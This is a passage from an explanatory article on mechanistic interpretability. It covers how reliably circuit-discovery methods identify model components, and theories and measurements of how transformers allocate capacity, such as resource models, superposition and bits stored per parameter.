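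These values are low but well above chance. Two random sets, each with a tenth of the heads and blocks, would overlap by about 0.05. Two random sets, each with 1% of the neurons (roughly the size of the neuron circuits in Gemma 2 2B), would overlap by about 0.005.

The two methods also tend to select different kinds of units. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG selects almost only MLP blocks. With RelP, attention heads make up 39% to 81% of the units in the Gemma 2 2B circuits, depending on the task. Part of this difference may arise because the two scores estimate slightly different effects. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's coefficients on the contrasting prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the two prompts.

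The broader conclusions were more repeatable than the lists of units. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods' results correlated at 0.92 for reuse, 0.87 for the specificity gap and 0.73 for necessity. We can therefore be fairly confident that neuron circuits are more specific than circuits of heads and blocks, but much less confident that a particular neuron belongs in a circuit.

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which lets researchers compare methods on shared tasks. Arora and colleagues report that RelP performs best of the attribution methods on it. That is a reason to prefer RelP, but it doesn't show that RelP finds the right circuit, because the benchmark scores circuits by how well they preserve the model's behaviour, and two quite different circuits can both do this well.

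### Several circuits that all work

Two methods could find different circuits because there is no single correct one. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether circuits are non-identifiable, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. They tested every subnetwork by removing all the neurons and connections outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

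Each of these circuits also had many possible interpretations. For example, XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", which are different algorithms with different intermediate steps. The researchers looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activity, and found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

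Starting from the algorithm didn't produce a single answer. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps, even when they intervened on those steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

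These counts make the problem look worse than it is. They include every subnetwork that works, so two of the 85 circuits may differ only by an unneeded connection. The search also tested only for sufficiency. If two circuits share no units and each is sufficient by itself, neither would pass a test of necessity.

It's hard to say what the results imply for language models, which are far larger than these networks and also do far more tasks. The number of explanations rose with network size but fell as the researchers trained the networks on more tasks, at least up to four.

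Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if the aim is practical. A researcher who wants to predict or change an output can use any circuit that allows this. Uniqueness matters more when measuring how much of the model a behaviour uses, because two valid circuits of different sizes give different answers.

### New prompts, new seeds and new settings

Even if a unique circuit exists, a finite sample of prompts may not be enough to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its average. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Some of the variation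 therefore comes from the model itself, and EAP's approximation adds more.

They then tested how this variation affects whole circuits. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one at random, with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out roughly a third. They ran EAP-IG on each dataset, for three tasks and three models. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561. It rose to 0.790 when they generated new datasets of the same kind, and to 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Circuits in the two Llama models, which have about a billion parameters each, were less stable than those in GPT-2 small.

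Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8. At an overlap of 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their connections.

Changing the settings had larger effects. The table shows circuits from the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B for choosing a later year. The researchers varied how they estimated the scores, how they combined scores across prompts, and whether they patched in activations from the contrasting prompt or average activations. They compared each circuit with a reference circuit of 28 connections. The number of shared connections is calculated from the overlaps and sizes they report.

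| Estimate | Combined by | Patched with | Connections | Shared with reference | Overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (reference) | Sum | Average | 28 | 28 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG | Sum | Contrasting prompt | 16 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EAP | Sum | Contrasting prompt | 23 | 15 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on activations | Sum | Contrasting prompt | 17 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG | Median | Contrasting prompt | 10 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

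Error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. All five circuits have about the same error, yet the largest has nearly three times as many connections as the smallest. The overlap index doesn't show whether a circuit is a smaller version of the reference circuit or a mostly different one. The circuit in the second row lies entirely within the reference circuit and differs only in leaving out some of its connections. The circuit in the last row shares just three of its ten connections with the reference circuit, so it is mostly a different circuit.

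Many of the circuits in this study also reproduced the model's behavior poorly, so their instability is weak evidence about whether accurate circuits are unstable. Across all tasks and models, the circuits from resampled datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. In the same Llama model, circuits for the task with two people had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

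Good circuits also vary. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the task with two people to test four search methods, running each with 30 random seeds and 100 prompts per seed. They tested EAP and EAP-IG, along with ACDC, which removes connections by testing them with activation patching, and Edge-SP, which trains a model of which connections to keep. They fixed every circuit at 963 connections. Each method produced a different circuit for every seed, even though the EAP-IG circuits agreed with the full model on 98% of new prompts on average.

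Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, so with 963 connections to choose, 30 different results are not surprising. On a task about acronyms, where the circuits had eight heads, EAP-IG produced only four different circuits. Since Geng and colleagues fixed the sizes in advance, their experiment can't show whether repeated analyses would agree on how large a circuit is.

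### What replaces the missing parts

In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that faithfulness scores change with the type of ablation. More recent work shows when the choice of ablation matters most.

Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation in place of zero ablation, and their main conclusions changed little. For circuits of heads and blocks, the losses in accuracy under the two ablations correlated at 0.97. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. The average specificity gap for the EAP-IG neuron circuits rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points, which strengthens the original finding.

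The choice matters more when researchers compare similar circuits. Geng and colleagues took pairs of circuits of the same size and scored each circuit by how closely its predicted probabilities matched the full model's. They also checked which circuit gave the right answer more often on new prompts. On most tasks, the right answer was defined as the full model's answer. The table shows how often the better-scoring circuit did worse on this check, for pairs found by the same method on four tasks in pretrained language models. Each column is for one type of replacement used in scoring.

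| Search method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Choosing at random would pick the worse circuit about half the time, or slightly less because some pairs tie. Zero ablation is therefore only a little better than chance at ranking these circuits. Using activations from other prompts instead led to fewer mistakes, which were usually small and lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points on average.

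The comparison favors scores computed by replacing activations with ones from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues made the same kind of replacement when they ran the circuits to check the answers. The higher error rates in the other two columns show that the types of ablation give different results, but not that activations from other prompts are the right choice.

Geng and colleagues attribute the mistakes to context distortion. The units inside a circuit receive unusual inputs when everything around them changes, and one circuit may happen to be less affected by this than another. To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the score had favoured the worse circuit and restored some of the original activations. With up to 50 attempts per pair, they found a set of activations that corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the correction also held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring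 about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. A ranking can therefore depend on a few inputs from outside the circuit.

### Tests and certificates

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, and whether it contains unneeded parts. Méloux and colleagues note in their variance study that these tests start from a circuit that has already been found. A circuit could pass them even if another sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit.

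Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address that gap. Their procedure works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability p.
2. Find a circuit using the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep only the units or connections that appear in more than a share τ of the circuits, after allowing for sampling error.

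The surviving units come with a guarantee that they would still belong to the circuit after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. The formula, rounded down to a whole number, is

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p

A changed prompt can affect a run only if it is not deleted. All r changed prompts are deleted with probability pʳ, so the changes can lower the rate at which a unit appears by at most 1 − pʳ. If the rate was above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which gives the formula. In their experiments on image models, Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives r of at most 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single change. The largest number of changes they report is 59, and covering that many at the same threshold requires deleting 99% of the prompts in each run.

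On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits and the ordinary EAP-IG circuits all answered every test prompt correctly, but the certified circuits used 38 to 75% fewer connections. On the task of choosing a later year, the certified circuit used 1% of the model's connections, compared with 4% for the ordinary circuit. The 1,000 repetitions took only about 2.4 times as long as a single run, because most of the calculations can be reused.

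The guarantee holds only for the chosen search method and settings. If EAP-IG consistently selects the wrong connection, that connection will still be certified. The certificate also doesn't show whether RelP would have selected it.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software to prove that a circuit's behaviour stays close to the full model's across a continuous range of inputs or replacement activations. This rules out a slightly different ablation breaking the circuit. So far they have applied the method only to image models, and exact proofs of this kind don't yet scale to large networks.

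### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

One way to choose among several valid circuits would be to take the smallest. But Hadad and colleagues show that a "minimal" circuit can mean four different things. Their example has six parts, v1 to v6, and two inputs, x1 and x2. The parts compute

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0

The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so its output is always equal to x2. All of the following circuits give the same output as the full network:

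| Circuit | What makes it minimal |
|---|---|
| v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | Removing at least one of the parts, such as v1, breaks it |
| v1, v2, v3 | Removing any single part breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together does not |
| v2, v4 | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| v1 | No smaller circuit works |

The last two circuits share no parts, and neither contains anything unneeded. A researcher who started from the full network and removed parts one at a time would not find either of them. The researcher could drop v6, but removing any other single part would change the output, so the search would stop at the five-part circuit, which meets the first and second standards in the table.

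The stronger guarantees require more tests. For a model with n parts, the number of tests grows with the logarithm of n for the weakest guarantee and may grow with n² for the second. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, n² is about a billion. To be certain of finding the smallest circuit by brute force, researchers would have to try every subset of the connections, which is impossible in practice.

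There may be no efficient way to find the smallest circuit for a behaviour. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that, in models of biological circuits, finding a smallest set of neurons whose removal eliminates a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because the proof relies on simulation of those biological circuits already being PSPACE-hard, whereas running a transformer on a prompt is comparatively quick. Hardness results also concern the worst case, and a trained model may be easier to analyse. Still, researchers have little reason to assume that a circuit found by a fast search is the smallest one.

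### Redundancy or noise

Two analyses can find different circuits without either being wrong, because models contain backups. Some heads take over when others fail, and Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers for most facts. If a model has two ways of producing an answer, one analysis may find the first and another the second.

Joint ablation can help test this. If two groups of units, A and B, back each other up, then removing both should do more damage than the separate effects would suggest:

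interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

If the groups differ only because of noise, the units that separate them should hardly matter, even when researchers remove them together.

In Xu, removing the five heads that attend to the right name raised Pythia 1B's accuracy on the task with two people by 7 percentage points. Removing five heads that attend to the other name lowered accuracy by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points, and the model then tended to prefer the wrong name. If the separate effects added, the drop would have been 33 − 7 = 26 points. The actual drop was 27 points larger, and this interaction suggests that the heads that attend to the right name do contribute to the right answer, although removing them alone hid this.

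Xu also describes these late heads and the earlier heads that attend to the previous token as redundant routes to the answer. The evidence for that is weaker, because the late heads could not make up for the loss of the earlier ones, which caused an 82-point drop. The two sets look more like successive stages of one process.

Random controls are just as important, because some groups of heads only appear to matter. On a task about continuing sequences such as days of the week, removing five selected heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 38 points. Xu then removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers, which lowered accuracy by an average of 21 points, with a standard deviation of 29.5. The selected heads may therefore be no more important than others in those layers.

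More data can also help tell redundancy from noise. If the circuits differ because the sample is small, they should become more alike as researchers add prompts. If the model has two separate routes and the search picks one or the other, the circuits should fall into distinct groups, and extra prompts won't necessarily merge them. In the variance study by Méloux and colleagues, the distribution of overlaps between circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes had more than one peak. We would expect this from distinct groups, but a few connections close to the cut-off could also produce it.

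The certified circuits are evidence that noise explains much of the variation between samples, at least on simple tasks in GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues discarded the connections that appeared inconsistently, and accuracy stayed at 100%. If EAP-IG had been switching between two complete routes, few connections on either route would have appeared consistently, and discarding the others should have broken the behaviour. The result fits a stable core plus connections that vary from sample to sample, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues also raise.

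The disagreement between EAP-IG and RelP could still have either explanation. A direct test would be to ablate the units that only EAP-IG selects, then the units that only RelP selects, then both sets together, and compare each result with ablating random sets of the same size and type. If ablating both sets together did much more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, that would point to redundancy. If none of the three ablations did more damage than its random control, the two methods would differ mainly in units that the model doesn't need for the task.

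## What it means for a module to use resources

Counting a circuit's units wouldn't be enough to measure how much of the model it uses, even if two analyses agreed on every unit, because neurons are only one of the model's limited resources.

### Capacity and computation

"Resource" can mean at least five things in a transformer. These are the amounts in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
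| MLP neurons | 458,752 (14,336 per layer) |
| Parameters | about 8 billion |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | 4,096 at each token position |
| Layers | 32 |
| Computation | roughly 16 billion operations per token |

A module can be small by one measure and large by another. The six "an" neurons are spread across six layers, while the 28 addition neurons are all in one layer.

Depth is also a different kind of limit. Many modules can work in the same layer at once without using it up, but the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another. In Shi's experiments, for example, the second step of a question could use a fact only if the fact arrived by the middle layers. Dimensions of the residual stream are an intermediate case, since a later part of the model may be able to clear a direction and reuse it.

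A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token, so the amount of computation hardly depends on which modules are active. The model multiplies by the same matrices whether the text is about Rome or arithmetic, using about two operations per parameter for each token. Attention adds computation that grows with the length of the text, but this doesn't depend on which circuit is active either. Even when no addition neuron fires, the model still has to compute those neurons' activations. The scarce resource is therefore capacity, meaning the room in the weights and the residual stream that another module could have used.

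A mixture of experts separates capacity from computation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. Such models usually use the same number of experts for each token, so the computation per token still depends little on the task. But a module inside an expert can't act on tokens that the router sends to other experts. An operation needed for many kinds of text may therefore have to be copied in several experts or placed in a part of the model that every token uses.

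The amount of computation varies more between tasks when a model writes out long reasoning before answering. A model that writes 2,000 tokens before its answer runs about 2,000 times, and harder problems tend to take more tokens. Each written token also re-enters the model at the first layer, so the model can use one module repeatedly and carry out more steps in a row than it has layers. A task that reuses a module this way might need little capacity but a lot of computation.

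### A model with constant shares

Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a simple theory of how networks divide their capacity. They treat neurons as the resource and subtasks as competitors for it. The theory has three hypotheses:

1. The loss (error) on a subtask is inversely proportional to the number of neurons allocated to it.
2. When a network becomes wider, every subtask's allocation grows by the same factor.
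3. The total loss is the sum of the losses on the subtasks.

For example, a subtask with 100 neurons would have 200 in a network twice as wide, and its loss would halve. The same would happen to every other subtask, so the total loss would halve too. If N is the number of allocated neurons,

total loss ∝ 1/N

To get from neurons to parameters, Song and colleagues assume that N grows in proportion to the width of the network, and that developers increase depth and width together. The number of parameters P is roughly width² × depth, so it grows as N³, and

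total loss ∝ P^(−1/3)

Halving the loss therefore takes eight times as many parameters. The exponent is close to the 0.34 measured for Chinchilla, a family of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study the effects of size. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity could be a coincidence.

The experiments behind the hypotheses used very small problems. In the simplest, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons learned to output x² when given x. The training objective was

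α · (task loss) + penalties on the size of the weights

A larger α makes accuracy more important relative to the penalties, so the network uses more neurons. Song and colleagues varied α from 1 to 512 and counted every neuron whose activity changed with the input. Across 16 random seeds per setting, the loss fell roughly as 1/N. Most other functions they tried gave the same result after a faster initial drop, though sin²(πx) did not.

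It isn't clear why the loss falls this way. Averaging out independent errors, which would reduce the squared error by a factor of N for N units, can't explain it. When Song and colleagues paired up neurons that each computed an approximate square, the errors of different pairs were almost perfectly correlated or anticorrelated.

They next gave a network two independent tasks, squaring x₁ and squaring x₂, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 in the loss. The first task got about 2.35 times as many neurons as the second, and this ratio stayed the same over a wide range of α. In a third experiment, a network with four hidden layers of 30 neurons learned

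√((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²)

Neurons in the third layer tracked the sum under the root, so the first three layers seem to compute the sum and the last layer seems to take the root. The number of active neurons rose together in all layers. The loss fell faster than 1/N at first, then in proportion to 1/N.

This is weak support for the second hypothesis, because the experiments varied α but not the network's width. They show that shares stay constant as a network of fixed size uses more of its neurons. Applying this result to wider networks is an extrapolation.

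The toy networks also showed no superposition. In the experiment with two tasks, each neuron was used for x₁, for x₂ or for neither. Song and colleagues suggest this was because the networks were large compared with what the tasks required. In a language model, where one neuron may serve several subtasks, it's much less clear what it means for neurons to be allocated to a subtask.

### The best split of the neurons

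Song and colleagues point out that constant shares would follow if training found the best way to divide the neurons. We can calculate that division. Suppose subtask i has weight wᵢ, so that the total loss is Σ wᵢ/Nᵢ, and the allocations Nᵢ must add up to N. At the best split, moving a neuron from one subtask to another can't lower the loss, so the marginal benefit wᵢ/Nᵢ² must be the same for every subtask. This gives

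Nᵢ = N · √wᵢ ÷ Σⱼ √wⱼ

The shares depend only on the weights, so they stay constant as N grows. They also differ less than the weights do: a subtask with four times the weight of another gets only twice as many neurons.

In the experiment with two squares, the best ratio is √(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = √3, or about 1.73, compared with the observed 2.35. The difference would cost very little:

| Ratio | Split of 100 neurons | Loss above the minimum |
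|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50 and 50 | 7.2% |
| 1.73 (best) | 63 and 37 | 0% |
| 2.35 (observed) | 70 and 30 | 2.2% |
| 3 (same as the weights) | 75 and 25 | 7.2% |

The experiment confirms that the ratio is constant but not that it has the value the theory implies. One possible reason is that the penalties applied to the size of the weights rather than the number of neurons, so some neurons may have been penalized more than others. The table also suggests that a module's size is only a rough guide to its importance, because quite different splits work almost equally well.

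### Larger modules or more of them

A rival theory says that a larger model has more modules, not larger ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks, or quanta, which a model learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the k-th most useful quantum has a frequency proportional to k^(−a), each quantum takes up the same capacity, and a model has room for n of them. The loss from the quanta it lacks is then

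Σ k^(−a) for k > n, which is roughly proportional to n^(−(a−1))

If a is 4/3, loss in the quantization model falls as the number of parameters to the power −1/3, as it does in the resource model. But the two models differ on what happens to any one module when capacity doubles. In the resource model, the module doubles in size and keeps the same share of the capacity. In the quantization model, the module stays the same size, so its share halves.

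Michaud and colleagues used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into groups that seem to depend on the same skill. They tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the expected kind of power law. Later, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reported that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. The theory also predicts no power-law improvement with size when a is exactly 1, which disagrees with observations. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds the amount of unique training text as a second limit on the number of quanta, because repeated passes over the same text don't supply new rare skills.

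Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a case that falls between the two theories. Their toy network learns a mixture of tasks through one shared layer of width N. Every task has many features, some more important than others, and each feature has a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utilities. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that within each task the features have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rule then gives:

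| Width | Features for the common task | Features for the rare task | Share of the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 15% |

At larger widths, the rare task's share settles near 19%, as the square-root rule predicts for weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The rule fits here because, with these importances, the loss left after n features is close to 1/n, as in the resource model. So shares are roughly constant once the network is wide enough for both tasks, but the rare task gets nothing in a narrow network. If the importances fell more slowly in one task than in the other, that task's share would keep growing with width.

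A wide network also has to keep what it learns from rare examples. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time. Narrow networks learned a little whenever the task appeared and lost it before the task appeared again, while wider ones accumulated what they learned. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, those tasks produce only weak updates, which no longer overwrite what the network learned from the rare one.

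The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, inserting new tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies. Only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex tasks. This counts against constant shares as a general law, because a rare task's share can be zero in a small model and grow in a larger one. Constant shares could still be a reasonable approximation for tasks that both a small and a large model have learned.

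### Fractions of a dimension

None of these counts allows for features that overlap. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a measure that does. If vᵢ is the vector that represents feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (vᵢ · vᵢ)² ÷ Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1, meaning it has a whole dimension to itself. Overlap makes the denominator larger and the capacity smaller.

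For example, take three features in two dimensions, represented by vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two of them is −1/2, and its square is 1/4. Each feature therefore has a capacity of

1 ÷ (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed this number. It can also be divided in other ways. If one feature has a dimension to itself and the other two point in opposite directions along the second, the capacities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2.

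The best way to divide capacity among features depends on how much each feature matters and how rarely it is active. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squares. Training should add capacity to a feature until a little more would reduce the loss no further than giving it to any other feature. A feature that would still reduce the loss more than the others after receiving a full dimension gets exactly one dimension, and a feature that would never reduce it enough gets no capacity.

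They use kurtosis to measure how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, strong activations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and sparse features have higher values. With three equally important features, two dimensions and a kurtosis of 9, their formula gives each feature 2/3 of a dimension. If one feature becomes 1.6 times as important as the others, it gets a full dimension, and the other two share the remaining one. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, features never share a dimension, so the two most important features get one each and the third gets nothing.

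For vectors of a given length, interference in this network adds a loss to each feature proportional to 1/Cᵢ − 1. This resembles the 1/N rule of the resource model, with the fraction of a dimension, Cᵢ, in place of the number of neurons, N. But the interference disappears once the feature has a full dimension, whereas in the resource model extra neurons always help.

Fractional capacity does not overcount shared parts, because the total for a layer is limited by definition. But the measure requires a complete list of features. If researchers missed the third feature in the example, they would calculate a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.8 for each of the other two, instead of the correct 2/3. The measure also applies to one layer at a time, so a module that spans several layers has a separate figure for each.

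### Interference as the price of sharing

In the 120-degree example, suppose the network stores the active features by adding their vectors and reads each feature back with a dot product. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, it reads back correctly as 1. The other two read as −1/2, which a ReLU sets to zero. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads as 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, half its true strength. Sharing therefore causes errors in this example only when features are active together.

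The virtual weights, or direct connections between features, also interfere. The example has nine of them, one for each pairing of a stored feature with a feature being read, although the network has only six parameters, two for each vector. Three of the virtual weights are 1 and do the intended job. The other six are −1/2 and exist only because the vectors overlap. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these unintended ones interference weights and describes them as essentially noise, which makes the loss worse or at least doesn't improve it.

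A toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions was trained twice, from different random starting points. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. These preliminary results fit the idea that only some of the connections belong to the circuits that training favours.

Olah and colleagues also give an example in which parameters are hard to count. Suppose a network has to double the strength of two features and stores them as the positive and negative sides of a single dimension. One weight of 2 then doubles both. If we count the parameters of each doubling circuit separately, we get two, although the network has one. Assigning half the weight to each circuit corrects the total but is still misleading, because removing one circuit wouldn't free half a weight for something else.

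The one-layer language model described in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows how a trained transformer tolerates interference. The model correctly ends "ACETYLCHOLINE" with "E", although none of the three routes to the output ranks that token first. The direct route from the current token "IN" scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP scores "ATION" highest. The model outputs "E" because all three routes give it a fairly high score, while the wrong tokens they score highest differ.

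The researchers measured each virtual weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The large but harmful weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. The size of a weight is therefore a poor measure of how much a circuit depends on it.

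By one estimate, about 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total benefit, while 13.6% provide 99%. The estimate comes from a sample and assumes that the benefits of separate weights add up. Even so, the number of weights the model needs clearly depends on the cut-off, as it does for pruned attribution graphs.

### The same exponent from opposite assumptions

Interference could also explain why larger models make better predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this on toy networks with m dimensions, similar to those in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When the networks represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on the frequencies of the features they left out, much as in the quantization model. When the networks used overlapping vectors to represent nearly all the features, the loss fell roughly in proportion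 to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies.

If vectors of length 1 spread out evenly in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. In four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m^(−0.91). For the Chinchilla models, Liu and colleagues inferred an exponent of −0.88.

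The resource model also predicts that loss falls as 1/width, but it assumes a network with more neurons than it needs, while this theory assumes one with far more features than dimensions. Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore worked on both papers, and the later paper says that the resource model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. A language model has a vocabulary of over 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so it seems closer to the network this theory describes.

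The evidence for the second theory is still limited. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps in the matrix that turns the final vector into logits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that these measurements don't show what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. It suggests testing whether interference can predict how the loss responds to changes in width or in the frequencies of features. That would be a better test than matching an exponent, since at least three theories can produce similar exponents.

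The two papers also disagree about depth. Song and colleagues conjecture that language models are already so deep that adding layers is useless, and that developers would do better to widen them. Liu and colleagues split the loss into a part that depends on width and a part that depends on depth. They expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters, which developers seem to have scaled up mainly by adding layers. They also find it plausible that the gains from extra computation at run time are related to this depth limit.

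### How many bits a parameter stores

Researchers can measure a model's capacity for facts more directly, in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so knowing which of eight equally likely cities someone was born in takes three bits. To measure capacity, researchers train a model on facts whose information content they know, test how many bits it has learned, and divide by the number of parameters.

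Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter has only 8 bits of precision. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models.

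The two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues trained models on uniformly random data, which contains no patterns, so the models could only memorize it. Their figure is therefore close to a total storage limit. Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can extract and use for other purposes. Storing facts in a form that lets the model answer questions probably takes up some of the space that random data could fill. They also found that their figure depends on training time and architecture, including whether the model is a mixture of experts.

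Later measurements are lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.00 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure excludes partly learned sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers that memorised random labels.

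| Source | Material stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random data | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts the model can use | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random sequences, in an adapter | at least 2.00 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |

Storage per parameter is evidently not the same for all transformers, though within each family storage seems to grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relation to estimate undisclosed model sizes by testing how many facts each model can reproduce.

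By these figures, a single fact needs very little capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses invented biographies that contain about 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per parameter, one biography needs the capacity of about 24 parameters. A single MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 parameters, enough for about 500 such biographies.

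A neuron can hold far more information than a single fact contains. If a traced circuit for one fact includes even one whole neuron, either that neuron is also used for many other things, or the model is using far more capacity than the fact requires. This comparison is rough, because real models may store facts less densely than models trained on invented facts, and an average over all the parameters doesn't show where any particular fact is stored.

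## From traces to measurements of resource use

A trace lists the units behind one output on one prompt. To get from there to a statement such as "this task uses 2% of the model's neurons", researchers have to decide how to combine prompts, how much of the behaviour a circuit must preserve, and what to do with units that several tasks share. There is no established method for this. The procedure below is a synthesis of steps that researchers have published separately, and it is untested as a whole:

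1. Trace many prompts from one task and score every unit on each prompt.
2. Combine the traces into a circuit for the task.
3. Fix a sufficiency level and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it when everything else is ablated.
4. Count the distinct units, layers and parameters in that circuit.
5. Divide any units that several tasks use among those tasks.
6. Compare the circuit with random sets of the same size and mix of types.
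7. Repeat everything on resampled prompts and report the range of sizes.

Most of these steps involve a choice that changes the final figure, sometimes by more than the differences between models that researchers want to measure.

### Combining the traces

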